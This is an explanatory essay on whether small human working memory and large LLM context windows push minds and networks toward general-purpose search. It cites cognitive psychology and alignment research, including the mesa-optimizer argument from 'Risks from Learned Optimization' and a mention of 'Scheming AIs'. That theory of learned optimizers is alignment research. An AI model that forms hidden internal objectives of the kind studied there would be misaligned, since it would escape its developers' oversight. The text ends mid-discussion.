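# Small Working Memory, Long Context Windows and the Pressure to Use General Procedures

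## What working memory and context windows are, and what the argument claims

People can hold and manipulate only a few pieces of information in their heads at once, such as the digits of a phone number they are about to dial or the carried digit in mental arithmetic. Psychologists call this small store working memory. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have very different limits. They store what they learned in training in billions of numbers, and they can take in the text of several novels while answering a single question.

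One argument about AI starts from this contrast and has two halves. A limit of a few items pushes people towards compact procedures that they can reuse in many situations, above all towards working out a plan from a goal. A model without that limit does not need such procedures, and may do just as well with a huge collection of specialised rules. Step by step:

1. A person can hold only a few items in mind while working on a problem.
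2. So a person cannot get by on a long list of special cases, and has to rely on a compact procedure that covers many of them.
3. Searching for a plan that reaches a goal is such a procedure.
4. A language model has an enormous permanent store and can also work with a very long text, so it is under no comparable pressure.
5. So a model may match human performance with little goal-directed search inside it.

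The conclusion matters for predicting what a model will do outside the situations it trained on. A system that plans towards a goal can find a new way to reach it when the old one fails, whereas a bundle of specialised rules is more likely to do something useless when no rule fits. The argument depends most on step 2, which is also the least secure of the five, because special cases could be stored in long-term memory, where the limit of a few items does not apply.

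### Seven chunks or four

The best-known figure for the limit is seven. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together two kinds of experiment. In one, a listener hears a tone and identifies it from a known set. As the set grows, people start to confuse the tones, and performance levels off at about 2.5 bits per judgment. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so 2.5 bits is enough to distinguish about six tones (2 to the power 2.5 is 5.7). In the other, people can repeat a list of about seven items immediately after hearing it.

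The two numbers are close, but they measure different things. The limit on judging tones is measured in bits, while the limit on repeating lists is measured in chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that long-term knowledge lets a person hold as one item. For example, the binary string 110010111001 has twelve digits, which is too many for most people to hold separately. Someone who has learned to read three binary digits as one ordinary digit (110 is 6, 010 is 2) can hold 6271 instead and unpack it when needed. The string still carries twelve bits, but the person holds only four items because the translation table is stored in long-term memory. Miller called this process recoding and thought it deserved far more attention from psychologists than it was getting.

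Recoding differs slightly from compression, which means representing information or behaviour in fewer bits by using its regularities or discarding detail. The string 101010101010 compresses well because it can be written as "10, six times". The string above has no such pattern, so all the saving from recoding it comes from what the person already knows.

Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treated seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and gathered evidence for a real limit of three to five chunks. The figures differ mainly because people group and rehearse items as they listen. Someone who repeats seven digits has usually done both, so the seven digits may be only three or four chunks. The lower figure appears when the task prevents grouping and rehearsal,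 for instance by presenting too much at once. Cowan also raised the possibility that only the focus of attention has a limited capacity, while other stores hold material briefly without attention and lose it with time. On that view, a span of seven reflects more than the capacity of the focus of attention.

Either number is small enough for the argument about compact procedures. It matters more that the limit is measured in chunks, because learning changes how much information fits into a chunk. How much a person can hold in mind therefore depends partly on what they have stored in long-term memory.

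### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists also disagree about what kind of limit this is. Most of the evidence comes from vision. In a typical task, a person sees a few coloured patches, waits a moment, and tries to pick the colour of one of them from a continuous range. The experimenter records how far off the answer is.

In the early models, working memory has about four slots, each of which holds one object without error, and a fifth object is not stored at all. Bays, Schneegans and colleagues describe the evidence against these models in *Representation and computation in visual working memory*. Memories become noisier as the number of items grows, and the noise already increases between one item and two, well before four slots could fill up. In resource models, which have no slots, a person has a fixed quantity of memory signal to spread over however many items there are. Each extra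 item makes memory of the others less precise, but there is no number at which the next item is shut out.

Defenders of slots have revised their models. One proposal let a single object occupy several slots and averaged the copies, which would explain why people remember a lone object so precisely. It has lost favour, partly because it fits the data across different loads less well than the best resource models. Newer slot models allow precision to vary continuously but still limit the number of items stored. The main evidence for these models is that some answers look like blind guesses, as if the person had stored nothing about that item. Bays and colleagues reply that resource models produce such answers too, because precision varies by chance from item to item and sometimes drops to almost nothing. They therefore consider the item limit unnecessary, but they are a party to the dispute,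 and other researchers still defend the limit.

The argument depends a little on whether working memory consists of strict slots or a shared resource. With strict slots, a plan that requires keeping five things in mind at once is impossible. With a shared resource, the person can attempt it but will make more mistakes, so the pressure towards simpler procedures would build up gradually. Either way, applying results about coloured patches to planning requires a further assumption, because remembering colours is different from keeping track of subgoals.

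### Weights, activations, tokens and the context window

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts text well. The developer then freezes them. The weights hold the model's knowledge from before a conversation begins, such as the capital of Peru and the grammar of German. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this parametric memory, because weights are also called parameters.

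Software first cuts a text into tokens, which Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?* describes as the smallest building blocks, such as part of a word or image. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms the list in layer after layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on the text, roughly as the running totals in a sum depend on the numbers being added, while the weights are like the rules of addition. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At each step the network can use the activations of earlier tokens, so a name on the first page can influence a word on the last.

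The context window is the maximum length of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it has to hold the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or tool results, and the model's answer, including the "thinking" tokens that the model generates before it replies.

Windows have grown quickly. Google's *Long context* puts earlier models at 8,000 tokens, with later ones at 32,000 and then 128,000. As of December 2026, about a million is normal for leading models:

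- Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, of which up to 128,000 can be output.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for that model, gives 1,050,000, made up of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output.
- Google Cloud's *Long context* gives 1 million as standard for the Gemini models.

Google estimates that a million tokens is about eight English novels of average length, and Anthropic puts it at three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A window's nominal size can be much larger than its effective context, which is the part that a model can use reliably on a given task. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count rises.

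### A memorised route and a map

The argument contrasts two ways of solving problems, and a commuter can illustrate both. She drives to work the same way every day, turning left at the bakery, crossing the bridge and turning right at the second light. Each landmark prompts her next move without her having to think about the office, so she occasionally drives halfway there on a Saturday by mistake. Each move follows a heuristic, a specialised rule that maps a recognisable kind of situation straight to a response.

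Then the city closes the bridge. Her turns now lead to a barrier, and she has no rule for what to do there. With a map, she can work from the goal instead. She finds the other crossings, traces each one to see whether it leads to the office, and compares those that do. This is goal-directed search, which means finding a plan by considering possible steps or subproblems and checking them against a goal. The same map and method will also get her to the dentist or the airport. General-purpose search is a search procedure that accepts many different goals and returns a plan for each.

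A general procedure can save a lot of storage. A town with 50 places has 50 × 49 = 2,450 trips from one place to another. A driver could memorise a route for each trip, or could keep one map and one method for reading it. Storage is usually measured here by description length, the number of bits needed to write down a procedure, regardless of how much computation it takes to run. The map and the method have a far shorter description length than the 2,450 routes.

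The clause "whatever it costs to run" obscures how much effort a procedure can take. Planning on the map takes minutes, and the planner has to keep track of which crossings she has ruled out and how long the best route so far would take. She can drive the memorised route with almost no thought, holding only the next turn in mind. This complicates the argument, because the compact procedure needs more working memory.

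Most real driving falls between the two. The commuter may know three routes and choose among them using the traffic news, or she may plan only as far as the first familiar road and follow habit from there. Searching also relies on heuristics, since people don't trace the streets that lead away from the office. It is therefore usually more informative to ask how many steps ahead a person or model looks, and how many different goals they can accept, than whether they search at all.

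### Which part of a model corresponds to which part of a person

Anthropic describes the context window as a "working memory" for the model, and Google compares it to short-term memory. The comparison is partly right, because the context window and human working memory both hold the material of the current task, and neither is permanent.

In other respects the window is closer to notes on paper. The text in it stays exact and the model can go back to any part of it, whereas a person's memory of even two colours is a little blurred. Notes can also hold far more than working memory can, such as the text of eight novels. Comparing four chunks with a million tokens is also misleading because the units differ. A chunk may be a whole phone number or a familiar chess position, while a token is often only part of a word.

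A fairer comparison is between a model with a context window and a person with a notebook. The model can search its window faster than the person can search the notebook, but this advantage is much smaller than you would expect from the raw numbers. It is harder to say what corresponds to the working memory of a person without paper. The closest match is probably the activations at a single token, which have a fixed size and never appear as text. A standard model does not revise the activations of earlier tokens, so it can correct an earlier step only in the tokens that follow.

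Weights are a better match for long-term memory. Both last, and both contain skills as well as facts. The main difference is that people form new long-term memories all day, while a model's weights don't change during use. Software can partly make up for this. An Anthropic lesson describes "written memory", in which the model writes a note during one conversation and the software puts it into the context of the next. It also describes compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled the window, and the summary replaces the original and may lose details. So on long enough tasks, models also have to decide what to keep, but only after hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a person has to after a handful of chunks.

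### Store, state and computation

The argument is that people can use only a limited number of rules because they can hold only a limited amount in mind, but these are limits on different resources. There are three resources to distinguish.

| Resource | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term store: what the system keeps permanently | Long-term memory | Weights |
| Working state: what it can hold and change while it works on one problem | Working memory, and paper if there is any | The text in the context window and the activations computed from it |
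| Computation: how much processing it can spend on the problem | Time and effort spent thinking | Arithmetic per token, multiplied by the number of tokens |

A system can have a lot of one of these and little of another, and it can sometimes use more of one to make up for less of another. Chunking, for example, uses long-term store to reduce the working state a task needs. A model that generates thinking tokens gets more working state and does more computation with the same weights.

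It also matters which resource is scarce. If long-term storage is too small to hold 2,450 routes, a map and a method for reading it work better. If computation is scarce, a memorised route is better because it is available immediately. If the working state is small, the answer is less obvious, because a search has to keep track of half-explored options and a habit does not. So the fact that people can hold about four chunks does not establish that they need compact procedures. That would also require either a long-term memory too small for the special cases (how large it is remains to be seen) or some reason why rules in long-term memory are hard to learn or use without first passing through working memory.

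## Conceptual arguments that limits favour search, and the objections

Several writers have argued that limits push a mind or a machine towards general procedures, but they start from different limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, names limits on time, computation and communication, but not working memory. People have to learn from less than a million hours of experience, each person has one brain with fixed processing power, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. AI developers can loosen all three limits by collecting more data, adding processors and copying a trained system.

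### Subgoals and the Rubik's cube

Griffiths argues that people set subgoals (intermediate targets, such as reaching the motorway on the way to another city) because their computation is limited. Subgoals divide a problem into parts that are small enough to solve. A system with enough computation could skip them and plan to the end. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien, and Griffiths thinks this is because those moves serve no subgoal that a person would recognise and only slightly raise the chance of winning many moves later.

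This explains subgoals better than it explains search. Planning all the way to the end is also search, and it takes far more computation than planning to a subgoal. So a limit on computation pushes people away from exhaustive search and towards a less demanding kind of search.

Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube, which has about 43 quintillion positions. A perfect solver never needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and he describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred move sequences, each for a particular stage, and work through subgoals such as completing one side.

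The gigantic table is a simplification. In 2010, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues used about 35 years of processor time to prove that 20 moves always suffice (*God's Number is 20*). They needed only a solution of 20 moves or fewer for each position, so they did not find the shortest solution for every position, which would have taken much longer.

A full table would also be too big for any current model. There are 18 possible moves, so storing the best next move takes a little over 4 bits per position, or about 1.8 × 10^20 bits in total. That is roughly ten million times what a trillion weights can hold at 16 bits each. So for some tasks, even a system with an enormous permanent store needs something more compact than a list of cases.

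Programs that find the shortest solutions to Rubik's Cube combine a table with a search. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, stored the exact number of moves needed to solve parts of the cube and used these numbers to guide a search over whole positions. Korf hypothesised that time multiplied by memory equals the number of positions, so doubling the memory halves the time. Grumser (2022) built nearly a terabyte of tables and found that the relation still held at sizes a thousand times greater. A solver can therefore use any mix of storage and computation.

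People who solve a Rubik's Cube quickly do little searching. In one of the most popular competition methods, a solver learns up to 119 move sequences, recognises the case in front of her and carries out the sequence that fits. These sequences are heuristics, and dividing the solve into subgoals keeps their number manageable. The cube is therefore good evidence that human limits favour compact methods, but this one is mostly a well-organised set of special cases.

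Griffiths's other two limits could also explain why human methods are compact, and neither explanation depends on how many items a person can hold in mind. Someone who sees few examples cannot learn a separate rule for every kind of case. By contrast, OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates with over 5,000 years of continuous speech. People can also pass on only those methods that are short enough to teach.

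### The compression argument

A similar argument about neural networks starts from how they are trained. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that itself carries out a search. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. It must search possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone are not enough, since a bottle cap reliably keeps water in without searching for anything.

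Their argument has four steps:

1. Some tasks require a complex policy, meaning a complicated mapping from situations to actions.
2. Training tends to favour simple policies over complex ones that perform equally well.
3. A policy can be simpler if it exploits what many situations have in common instead of memorising an answer for each.
4. A search procedure does exactly this. The network stores only how to look for good actions, and works out the details when it runs.

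Suppose a network has to output a path through one long maze, which it receives as input. Training could produce a list of every turn, or a short procedure that finds a path through any maze. If the pressure for a short description is strong enough, training will produce the procedure, even though the network has never seen a second maze. The maze has to be long because a choice between left and right takes one bit to store, while a path-finding procedure might take 1,500 bits (a few lines of code). For a maze with fewer than 1,500 turns, the list would be shorter.

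Sometimes a compact policy involves no search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a few simple rules give perfect play in noughts and crosses. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules, but a single strategy, looking ahead with the help of heuristics, works well in all of those positions.

They also expect search to pay off more as tasks become more varied, and they sketch a formula for this. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Some of this can go into building a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation it meets. Building it costs f(x), and training spreads the rest over all N situations as heuristics. Each situation then receives

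(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P = 10,000 bits, and a search procedure takes 5,000 bits to build and supplies 50 bits for each situation. With 10 situations, heuristics alone give 1,000 bits each, while building the search procedure gives 5,000/10 + 50 = 550. With 1,000 situations, heuristics alone give 10 bits each, while building the search procedure gives 5,000/1,000 + 50 = 55.

This formula does not include the size of the network. Training is the scarce resource, so a huge model would be under the same pressure to use search as a small one, which counts against the idea that a large store removes that pressure. But the formula assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which makes heuristics look worse than they are. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model.

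John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), gave a reason why training might favour compact policies in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. When a policy depends on fewer weights, more of the other weights can take any value, so more settings of the network produce that policy. Suppose a policy works only if 10 particular weights each fall within the right tenth of their range. One in 10^10 settings would produce it, compared with one in 10^20 for a policy that needs 20 such weights. Training is then much more likely to find the simpler policy.

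Wentworth also objected to the common picture of search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, ignoring which store to visit, and then picks a store near where she will be. Ignoring most of the constraints at first is called relaxing the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a rough guide to where to look. Relaxation produces useful heuristics like this for many kinds of problem, so a general search does not need a separate set for every goal.

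Searches also contain smaller searches. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner may look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can find both routes if it accepts any destination. Wentworth expects this to favour search procedures that can take many goals over ones with a single goal built in.

This style of planning suits a small working memory because the shopper thinks about only one or two constraints at a time. A limit of a few chunks may therefore explain why people break problems into parts when they search, which is a narrower claim than saying the limit makes them search.

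### Does training select for short programs?

Shortly before Wentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov argued that the compression argument fails for the way developers train networks, which is by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce a network's errors. Programmers like short code because it saves them time, and they often accept extra work for the computer to get it. In gradient descent, developers fix the number of layers and the amount of arithmetic and memory beforehand, then adjust the weights to get the best performance within those limits.

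Leaving weights unused saves nothing under these conditions, while a search uses computation that could have improved a direct answer. For example, a network with 50 layers that needs five of them to look one move ahead in a game could either follow a single line of play for ten moves or use all 50 layers to analyse the current position in more detail. The search's short description is no reason to prefer it here.

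In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two senses in which a network's algorithm can be short. It can make a short program when rewritten in a language such as Python, or it can use few of the network's weights. For search, the two can differ a lot. A loop in Python takes the same few lines however many times it runs, but a network that passes through each layer once needs a fresh copy of the weights for each repetition. Carlsmith finds the pressure to save weights more plausible, because the network can use weights freed from one task for another.

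In a comment on Wentworth's essay, which partly changed his mind, Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect search inside networks, despite the resources search requires. But he thought the point about searches within searches applied only to recurrent networks, which run their results through the same weights repeatedly. Transformers, the standard design for language models, do not do this within a single pass.

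He still rejected the compression argument. In his view, networks generalise because of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the sum of the squared weights small. He thought small weights were different from a short program. He also doubted that most weights are free to vary. If they were, developers should be able to make versions of GPT-3 with 10 to 100 times fewer weights, but performance dropped sharply after a reduction by a factor of about two.

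Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be more closely related than Vendrov thought. By his calculations, a network that computes fewer independent features has more neighbouring settings that work equally well. He also found the shrinking test unconvincing. Even if the weights can change freely in only half of the possible directions, that is a great deal of freedom, and it may lie in combinations of weights, so that no single weight can be removed. Vendrov said that an equivalence between the two kinds of simplicity would be decisive for him.

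Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, later proved part of the connection. He measures a network's complexity by the share of all weight settings that behave almost exactly as it does. If that share is one in 1,024, the complexity is log2(1,024) = 10 bits. He then considers an ideal learner that starts with every setting equally likely and updates the probabilities as data come in. Its total prediction error is at most the error of any chosen network, plus that network's complexity in bits, plus a small term for the inexact match in behaviour. So if a large share of the settings behave like a good predictor, the learner needs little data to match it.

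This supports Wentworth's claim about free weights, though for an ideal learner rather than gradient descent. The further step from many weight settings to a short program is still a conjecture. Bushnaq suspects that programs can imitate networks with little overhead, but that some kinds of network can't do the same for programs. He has not managed to prove that transformers can, even when they write out intermediate steps. The programs in his comparison also have limited running time and memory, so even a complete proof would not answer Vendrov's point about how much computation search needs.

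Even if training does select for compact algorithms, they may not be general-purpose searches. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay in favour of the compactness hypothesis, uses as a leading example a small network trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The network first memorises sums and later develops a neat trigonometric method. Although this method scores every possible answer against the sum it has computed, it cannot be given any goal other than addition, and it does not plan a sequence of steps.

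Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth only requires that it accept many kinds of goal and return a plan for each. A planner who weighs three well-chosen options is searching by Wentworth's definition but barely searching by Vendrov's.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, raised a point that Wentworth agreed he had missed. Agents keep facing new problems whose answers they cannot have memorised, and if failure is fatal, only agents with some general ability survive. Unlike the compression argument, this one does not depend on limited resources, because even an agent with unlimited memory would have no stored answer to a new problem.

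How much this affects a language model depends on how varied its training is, because problems it meets only after training cannot have shaped its weights. Novelty also favours general methods other than search. The commuter whose bridge has closed can plan a new route on a map, but she might do nearly as well with the rule "follow the diversion signs".

### Short descriptions, time and state

The original paper already contained part of Vendrov's objection. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour search, but a penalty on running time to work against it. Under such a penalty, it is better to do the work during training and leave the network with ready-made heuristics.

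They also expect the ability to save intermediate results and recall them later to favour search, because a system can then continue a long computation where it left off. Without that ability, it has to finish everything before it produces its output, which acts like a penalty on time.

A person without paper keeps intermediate results in working memory, so a small working memory should make search harder for people, and a long context window should make it easier for models. This contradicts the argument about human limits and long context windows, which sounds plausible because it applies a conclusion about description length to working state.

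Hubinger and colleagues mention one human limit that fits the compression argument better. Evolution selects DNA, which builds the brain only indirectly, and they think this puts pressure on the brain's structure to be compressible. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. The genetic bottleneck could help explain why people are born with general learning and planning abilities. It explains less about what they learn afterwards, because learned habits do not have to be encoded in genes.

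### A town with 100 places

A small example shows how the resources trade off. A town has 100 places, each with four exits, and every road is two-way, so there are 100 × 4 / 2 = 200 roads. A driver wants to be able to get from any place to any other.

She could use a table that gives the next exit for every combination of current place and destination. It has 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. Choosing one of four exits takes 2 bits, so the whole table takes 19,800 bits.

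Or she could use a map that records where each of the 400 exits leads. Identifying one of 100 places takes log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, so the map takes about 2,700 bits. She also needs a search routine, which might take another 1,500 bits. The saving is larger in bigger towns. With 1,000 places, the table takes about 2 million bits, while the map and routine together take about 41,000. In towns with fewer than about 35 places, though, the table is smaller because the routine takes more bits than the map saves.

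The map is also easier to keep up to date. If a road closes, the driver corrects two entries on the map, one for each end. In the table, about a quarter of the entries at each end will typically have used that road, so around 50 entries are now wrong, and other entries will still send her towards the closure.

However, the map needs more working state. The search starts at the driver's position and looks up the four places its exits lead to. It then looks up where each of those leads, skipping any place it has already reached, and continues outwards until it finds the destination. It has to store every place it has reached and how it got there, which can mean all 100 places. With the table, the driver only has to remember where she is and where she is going.

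She could use less working state by trying one route at a time and forgetting each failure. Suppose the town is a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges connect. The farthest place is ten steps away, so she never has to hold a longer route than that. But even if she never turns straight back, there are 4 × 3^9 = 78,732 ten-step routes, and she may have to try a large share of them.

On such a regular grid, if she knows the row and column of each place, she can do even better by driving east or west to the right column, then north or south to the right row. This rule is shorter than the map and needs no search.

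| Method | Permanent storage | Held while working | Work for one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-exit table | 19,800 bits | Current place and destination | One lookup per step |
| Map, searching outwards | About 2,700 bits plus the routine | Up to 100 places | At most 400 exits checked |
| Map, one route at a time | About 2,700 bits plus the routine | The destination and a route of up to ten steps | Up to tens of thousands of routes |
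| Column-then-row rule (regular grid only) | A sentence or two | Current place and destination | One comparison per step |

A driver who can hold four chunks in working memory and has no paper could follow the table or the column-then-row rule if she had learned it, but could not carry out the outward search. She might prefer the map because 9,900 entries are a lot to learn, but that reason concerns learning and long-term storage and would apply equally if she could hold 40 chunks.

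A language model has room for either method. Its weights can easily store 19,800 bits, and its context window can hold notes on 100 places. In this town, the method it learned would therefore depend on factors other than storage or working state, such as how many trips it saw in training, how often the roads changed and whether it could write out intermediate steps before answering.

### Working out the answer now or in advance

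Beren Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, makes the dispute clearer. Direct optimisation means working out a good answer when the problem arrives, as a chess program does when it looks through possible moves. Amortised optimisation means learning from many solved examples a mapping that leads straight from a problem to an answer. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial computation is spread over every use.

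In the town, one search outwards from a destination finds the best exit towards it from every other place. A planner can therefore fill the whole table with 100 searches, which check at most 40,000 exits in total. Planning each trip separately takes up to 400 checks, so the table starts to save checks after about 100 such trips, provided that the roads stay the same.

The methods also fail in different ways. A direct optimiser with an accurate model of the problem and enough computation can find an answer unlike any it has produced before. For example, a chess program with the rules and a lot of computing power can play extremely well without having seen a game. An amortised player would need millions of games, and its play in unfamiliar positions depends on how well its learned mapping generalises. Direct optimisation has trouble when each step offers a huge number of options or when much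 of the situation is hidden, which is common outside board games.

Many systems combine search with amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used learned judgments to decide which moves its search should examine. Millidge thinks people also combine the two, and he expects advanced AI to do the same while relying mostly on amortised optimisation, though he says he is highly uncertain.

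In these terms, the argument about working memory is that people have to rely on direct optimisation, while language models can get by on amortised answers. A large store of weights does make amortised answers easier to hold, but the objection about working state still applies, because a small working memory should push people towards amortised answers too.

Millidge doubted that a powerful search would form within one pass through a network, since the number of layers is fixed and no step can repeat. He thought one could form across several passes, since each pass can read the tokens that earlier ones produced, but that this would probably be difficult when a model is only learning to predict text. A scratchpad or an external memory makes it easier to carry information from one pass to the next. In his view, asking a model to reason step by step already produces a very basic form of direct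 optimisation. Models that generate thinking tokens before answering now do this routinely, and a longer context window gives them more room for it.

Millidge summarises research on people that supports the same conclusion. People plan when a task is new and difficult and they have energy to spare. When they do several things at once, and so have less working memory for each, they respond almost entirely out of habit.

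## Formal models of what a memory limit makes optimal

In *Human Problem Solving*, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell use a short list of human limits to explain how people solve problems. In their account, a person carries out one mental process at a time, and each process takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Short-term memory holds only a few symbols. Long-term memory is practically unlimited and quick to read, but storing one new symbol in it takes five to ten seconds.

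Someone with these limits has to search step by step and can take only a few steps. People thinking aloud about a problem pass through roughly ten states of knowledge a minute, where a state of knowledge is what they have worked out so far. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, so a person who tested five a minute would need about a month. Many people solve it within ten minutes. They begin with the column they know most about, where 5 + 5 gives T = 0 and carries a 1. In another column O plus E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9, and T is already 0. By always moving to the most constrained column, they can find six of the nine letters without trial and error.

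This method also needs little memory. Each digit is certain once the solver has worked it out, so she can write it over the letter and never has to remember which guesses failed.

### Looking four moves ahead

The memory a search needs depends on the order in which it examines the possibilities. Suppose a game offers 30 moves in every position and a player wants to look four moves ahead. Breadth-first search examines every position one move ahead, then every position two moves ahead, and so on. Depth-first search follows one line of play to its end before starting the next, so it has to store only the untried alternatives along the current line. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth give the memory needed as b^d for breadth-first search and b × d for depth-first search, with b options per step and d steps. In this game, breadth-first search stores up to 30^4 = 810,000 positions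 and depth-first search about 30 × 4 = 120. However, according to the textbook *Foundations of computational agents*, depth-first search may run forever, even if a solution exists on another line.

A player needs even less memory if she returns to the starting position after each line, like the driver who tried one route at a time. If she tries the moves in a fixed order, she has to remember only the current four moves. Backtracking search, which Stanford CS221's *Tree search* describes, also needs memory only for the current path. However, restarting takes more work. The whole tree contains about 838,000 positions, but replaying all 810,000 lines from the start takes 3.24 million moves, nearly four times as many.

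Chess players search in much this way. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that every player he studied explored a few lines of play with hardly any branches, and went back to the base position after each one. He called this progressive deepening.

Simon and Newell point out that the rules of chess do not force players to use progressive deepening. A program can keep a list of all the promising positions and always continue from the best one, so it does not persist with a line that has stopped looking good. A checkmate-finding program that worked this way appeared to be much more efficient than progressive deepening. People can't use this method because the list is too long for short-term memory, and copying it into long-term memory would take too much time.

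The small short-term memory therefore explains the shape of the search, but not why players look at so few lines. Slow thinking is enough to explain that, since at ten positions a minute even a player with a perfect memory would need 56 days to examine 810,000. Neither limit explains why people search instead of recalling an answer. The choice of problems does, because Simon and Newell studied problems that were hard for the people solving them, which mostly rules out a remembered solution.

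Simon and Newell also wrote that a system able to store symbols in long-term memory within milliseconds might solve problems quite differently. A context window offers similar storage, where a model could list promising positions that a person would lose track of.

### The best program for a given machine

Simon and Newell identified which searches a person can carry out. Many later models also calculate which of the available strategies performs best. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out a general version of this approach, based on bounded optimality, an idea from AI. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. For example, the best chess program a pocket calculator could run would be bounded-optimal for the calculator, even though it would play badly.

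A formal model of a memory limit is more precise than the claim that people have limited minds, which is compatible with many ways of thinking. The modeller has to specify the task and the limit, and can then derive a strategy. But the result depends heavily on the choice of limit, and models of limited cognitive resources often differ in which resource they treat as scarce.

### Policy compression

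One group of models limits how much a person's choice can depend on the situation she is in. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested such a model, which they had set out in 2021. It measures this dependence by mutual information, the number of bits that a person's action reveals on average about her situation:

I(S;A) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log2[π(a|s) / P(a)]

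Here P(s) is how often situation s comes up, π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in it, and P(a) is how often she takes that action overall. If she does the same thing everywhere, I(S;A) is zero. The model assumes that she earns as much reward as possible while keeping I(S;A) within her capacity. The best policy then has the form

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s,a))

where Q(s,a) is the reward she can expect from action a in situation s, and β increases with her capacity. When β is close to zero, she mostly repeats her most frequent actions. When it is large, she does whatever is best in the current situation.

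Suppose a person sees one of eight equally common pictures, and each has its own correct key, worth one point. She needs log2(8) = 3 bits to get a perfect score. If she can use only 1 bit, β is about 2.47. All the keys are equally common overall, so P(a) makes no difference, and she presses the correct key e^2.47 ≈ 11.8 times as often as any particular wrong one. She is right 11.8 / (11.8 + 7), or about 63%, of the time.

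Even with this tight limit, the best policy here is a noisy version of the full one rather than a simple rule. If she instead learned two of the pictures and pressed a third key for the other six, she would need 1.06 bits, slightly more than she has, and would be right only three times out of eight.

Habits appear when some actions are correct more often than others, because a person who is short of capacity tends to do what she usually does. Suppose she sees three equally common pictures, and the first key is correct for two of them and the second key for the third. A perfect score takes only 0.92 bits, because she doesn't need to distinguish the first two pictures. With half a bit, the best policy is right about 92% of the time. She wrongly presses the first key on 18% of trials with the third picture, but wrongly presses the second key on only 4% of the other trials.

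Lai and Gershman tested this bias with 200 people online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each picture. People favoured the keys they pressed most often, and more strongly when several pictures shared a correct key. Time pressure made their choices depend less on the picture. The researchers matched the average and maximum rewards across conditions, so differences in motivation are unlikely to explain the results. The models they tried without a penalty on complexity could not reproduce the pattern.

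The limit may be mental effort that rises with I(S;A), instead of a fixed maximum. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a model with effort proportional to the square of I(S;A) best fitted people's choices. In that model, the second bit takes three times as much effort as the first.

I(S;A) depends only on what a person does. Someone who remembers which key goes with each picture and someone who works it out each time have the same I(S;A) if they press the same keys. So a limit on I(S;A) only gives people a reason to ignore some differences between situations. It gives them no reason to prefer planning to a table of special cases.

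### Limits on description length

A procedure can have a short description and still need a lot of information for each decision. "Press the key with the number on the screen" is a short rule, but with eight equally likely numbers it uses 3 bits per decision. Conversely, a list that assigns an arbitrary yes or no to each of 1,000 words takes 1,000 bits to write down, but each answer carries at most 1 bit about the word. A limit on description length can therefore favour different behaviour from a limit on information per decision, I(S;A).

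In *Heuristics from Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on many small decision problems so that it learned how to approach a new one. Each problem involved choosing the better of two options based on several attributes, much as you might guess which of two flats has the higher rent based on their size, age and distance from the centre. They limited the network's description length by penalising it for the number of bits needed to describe its weights.

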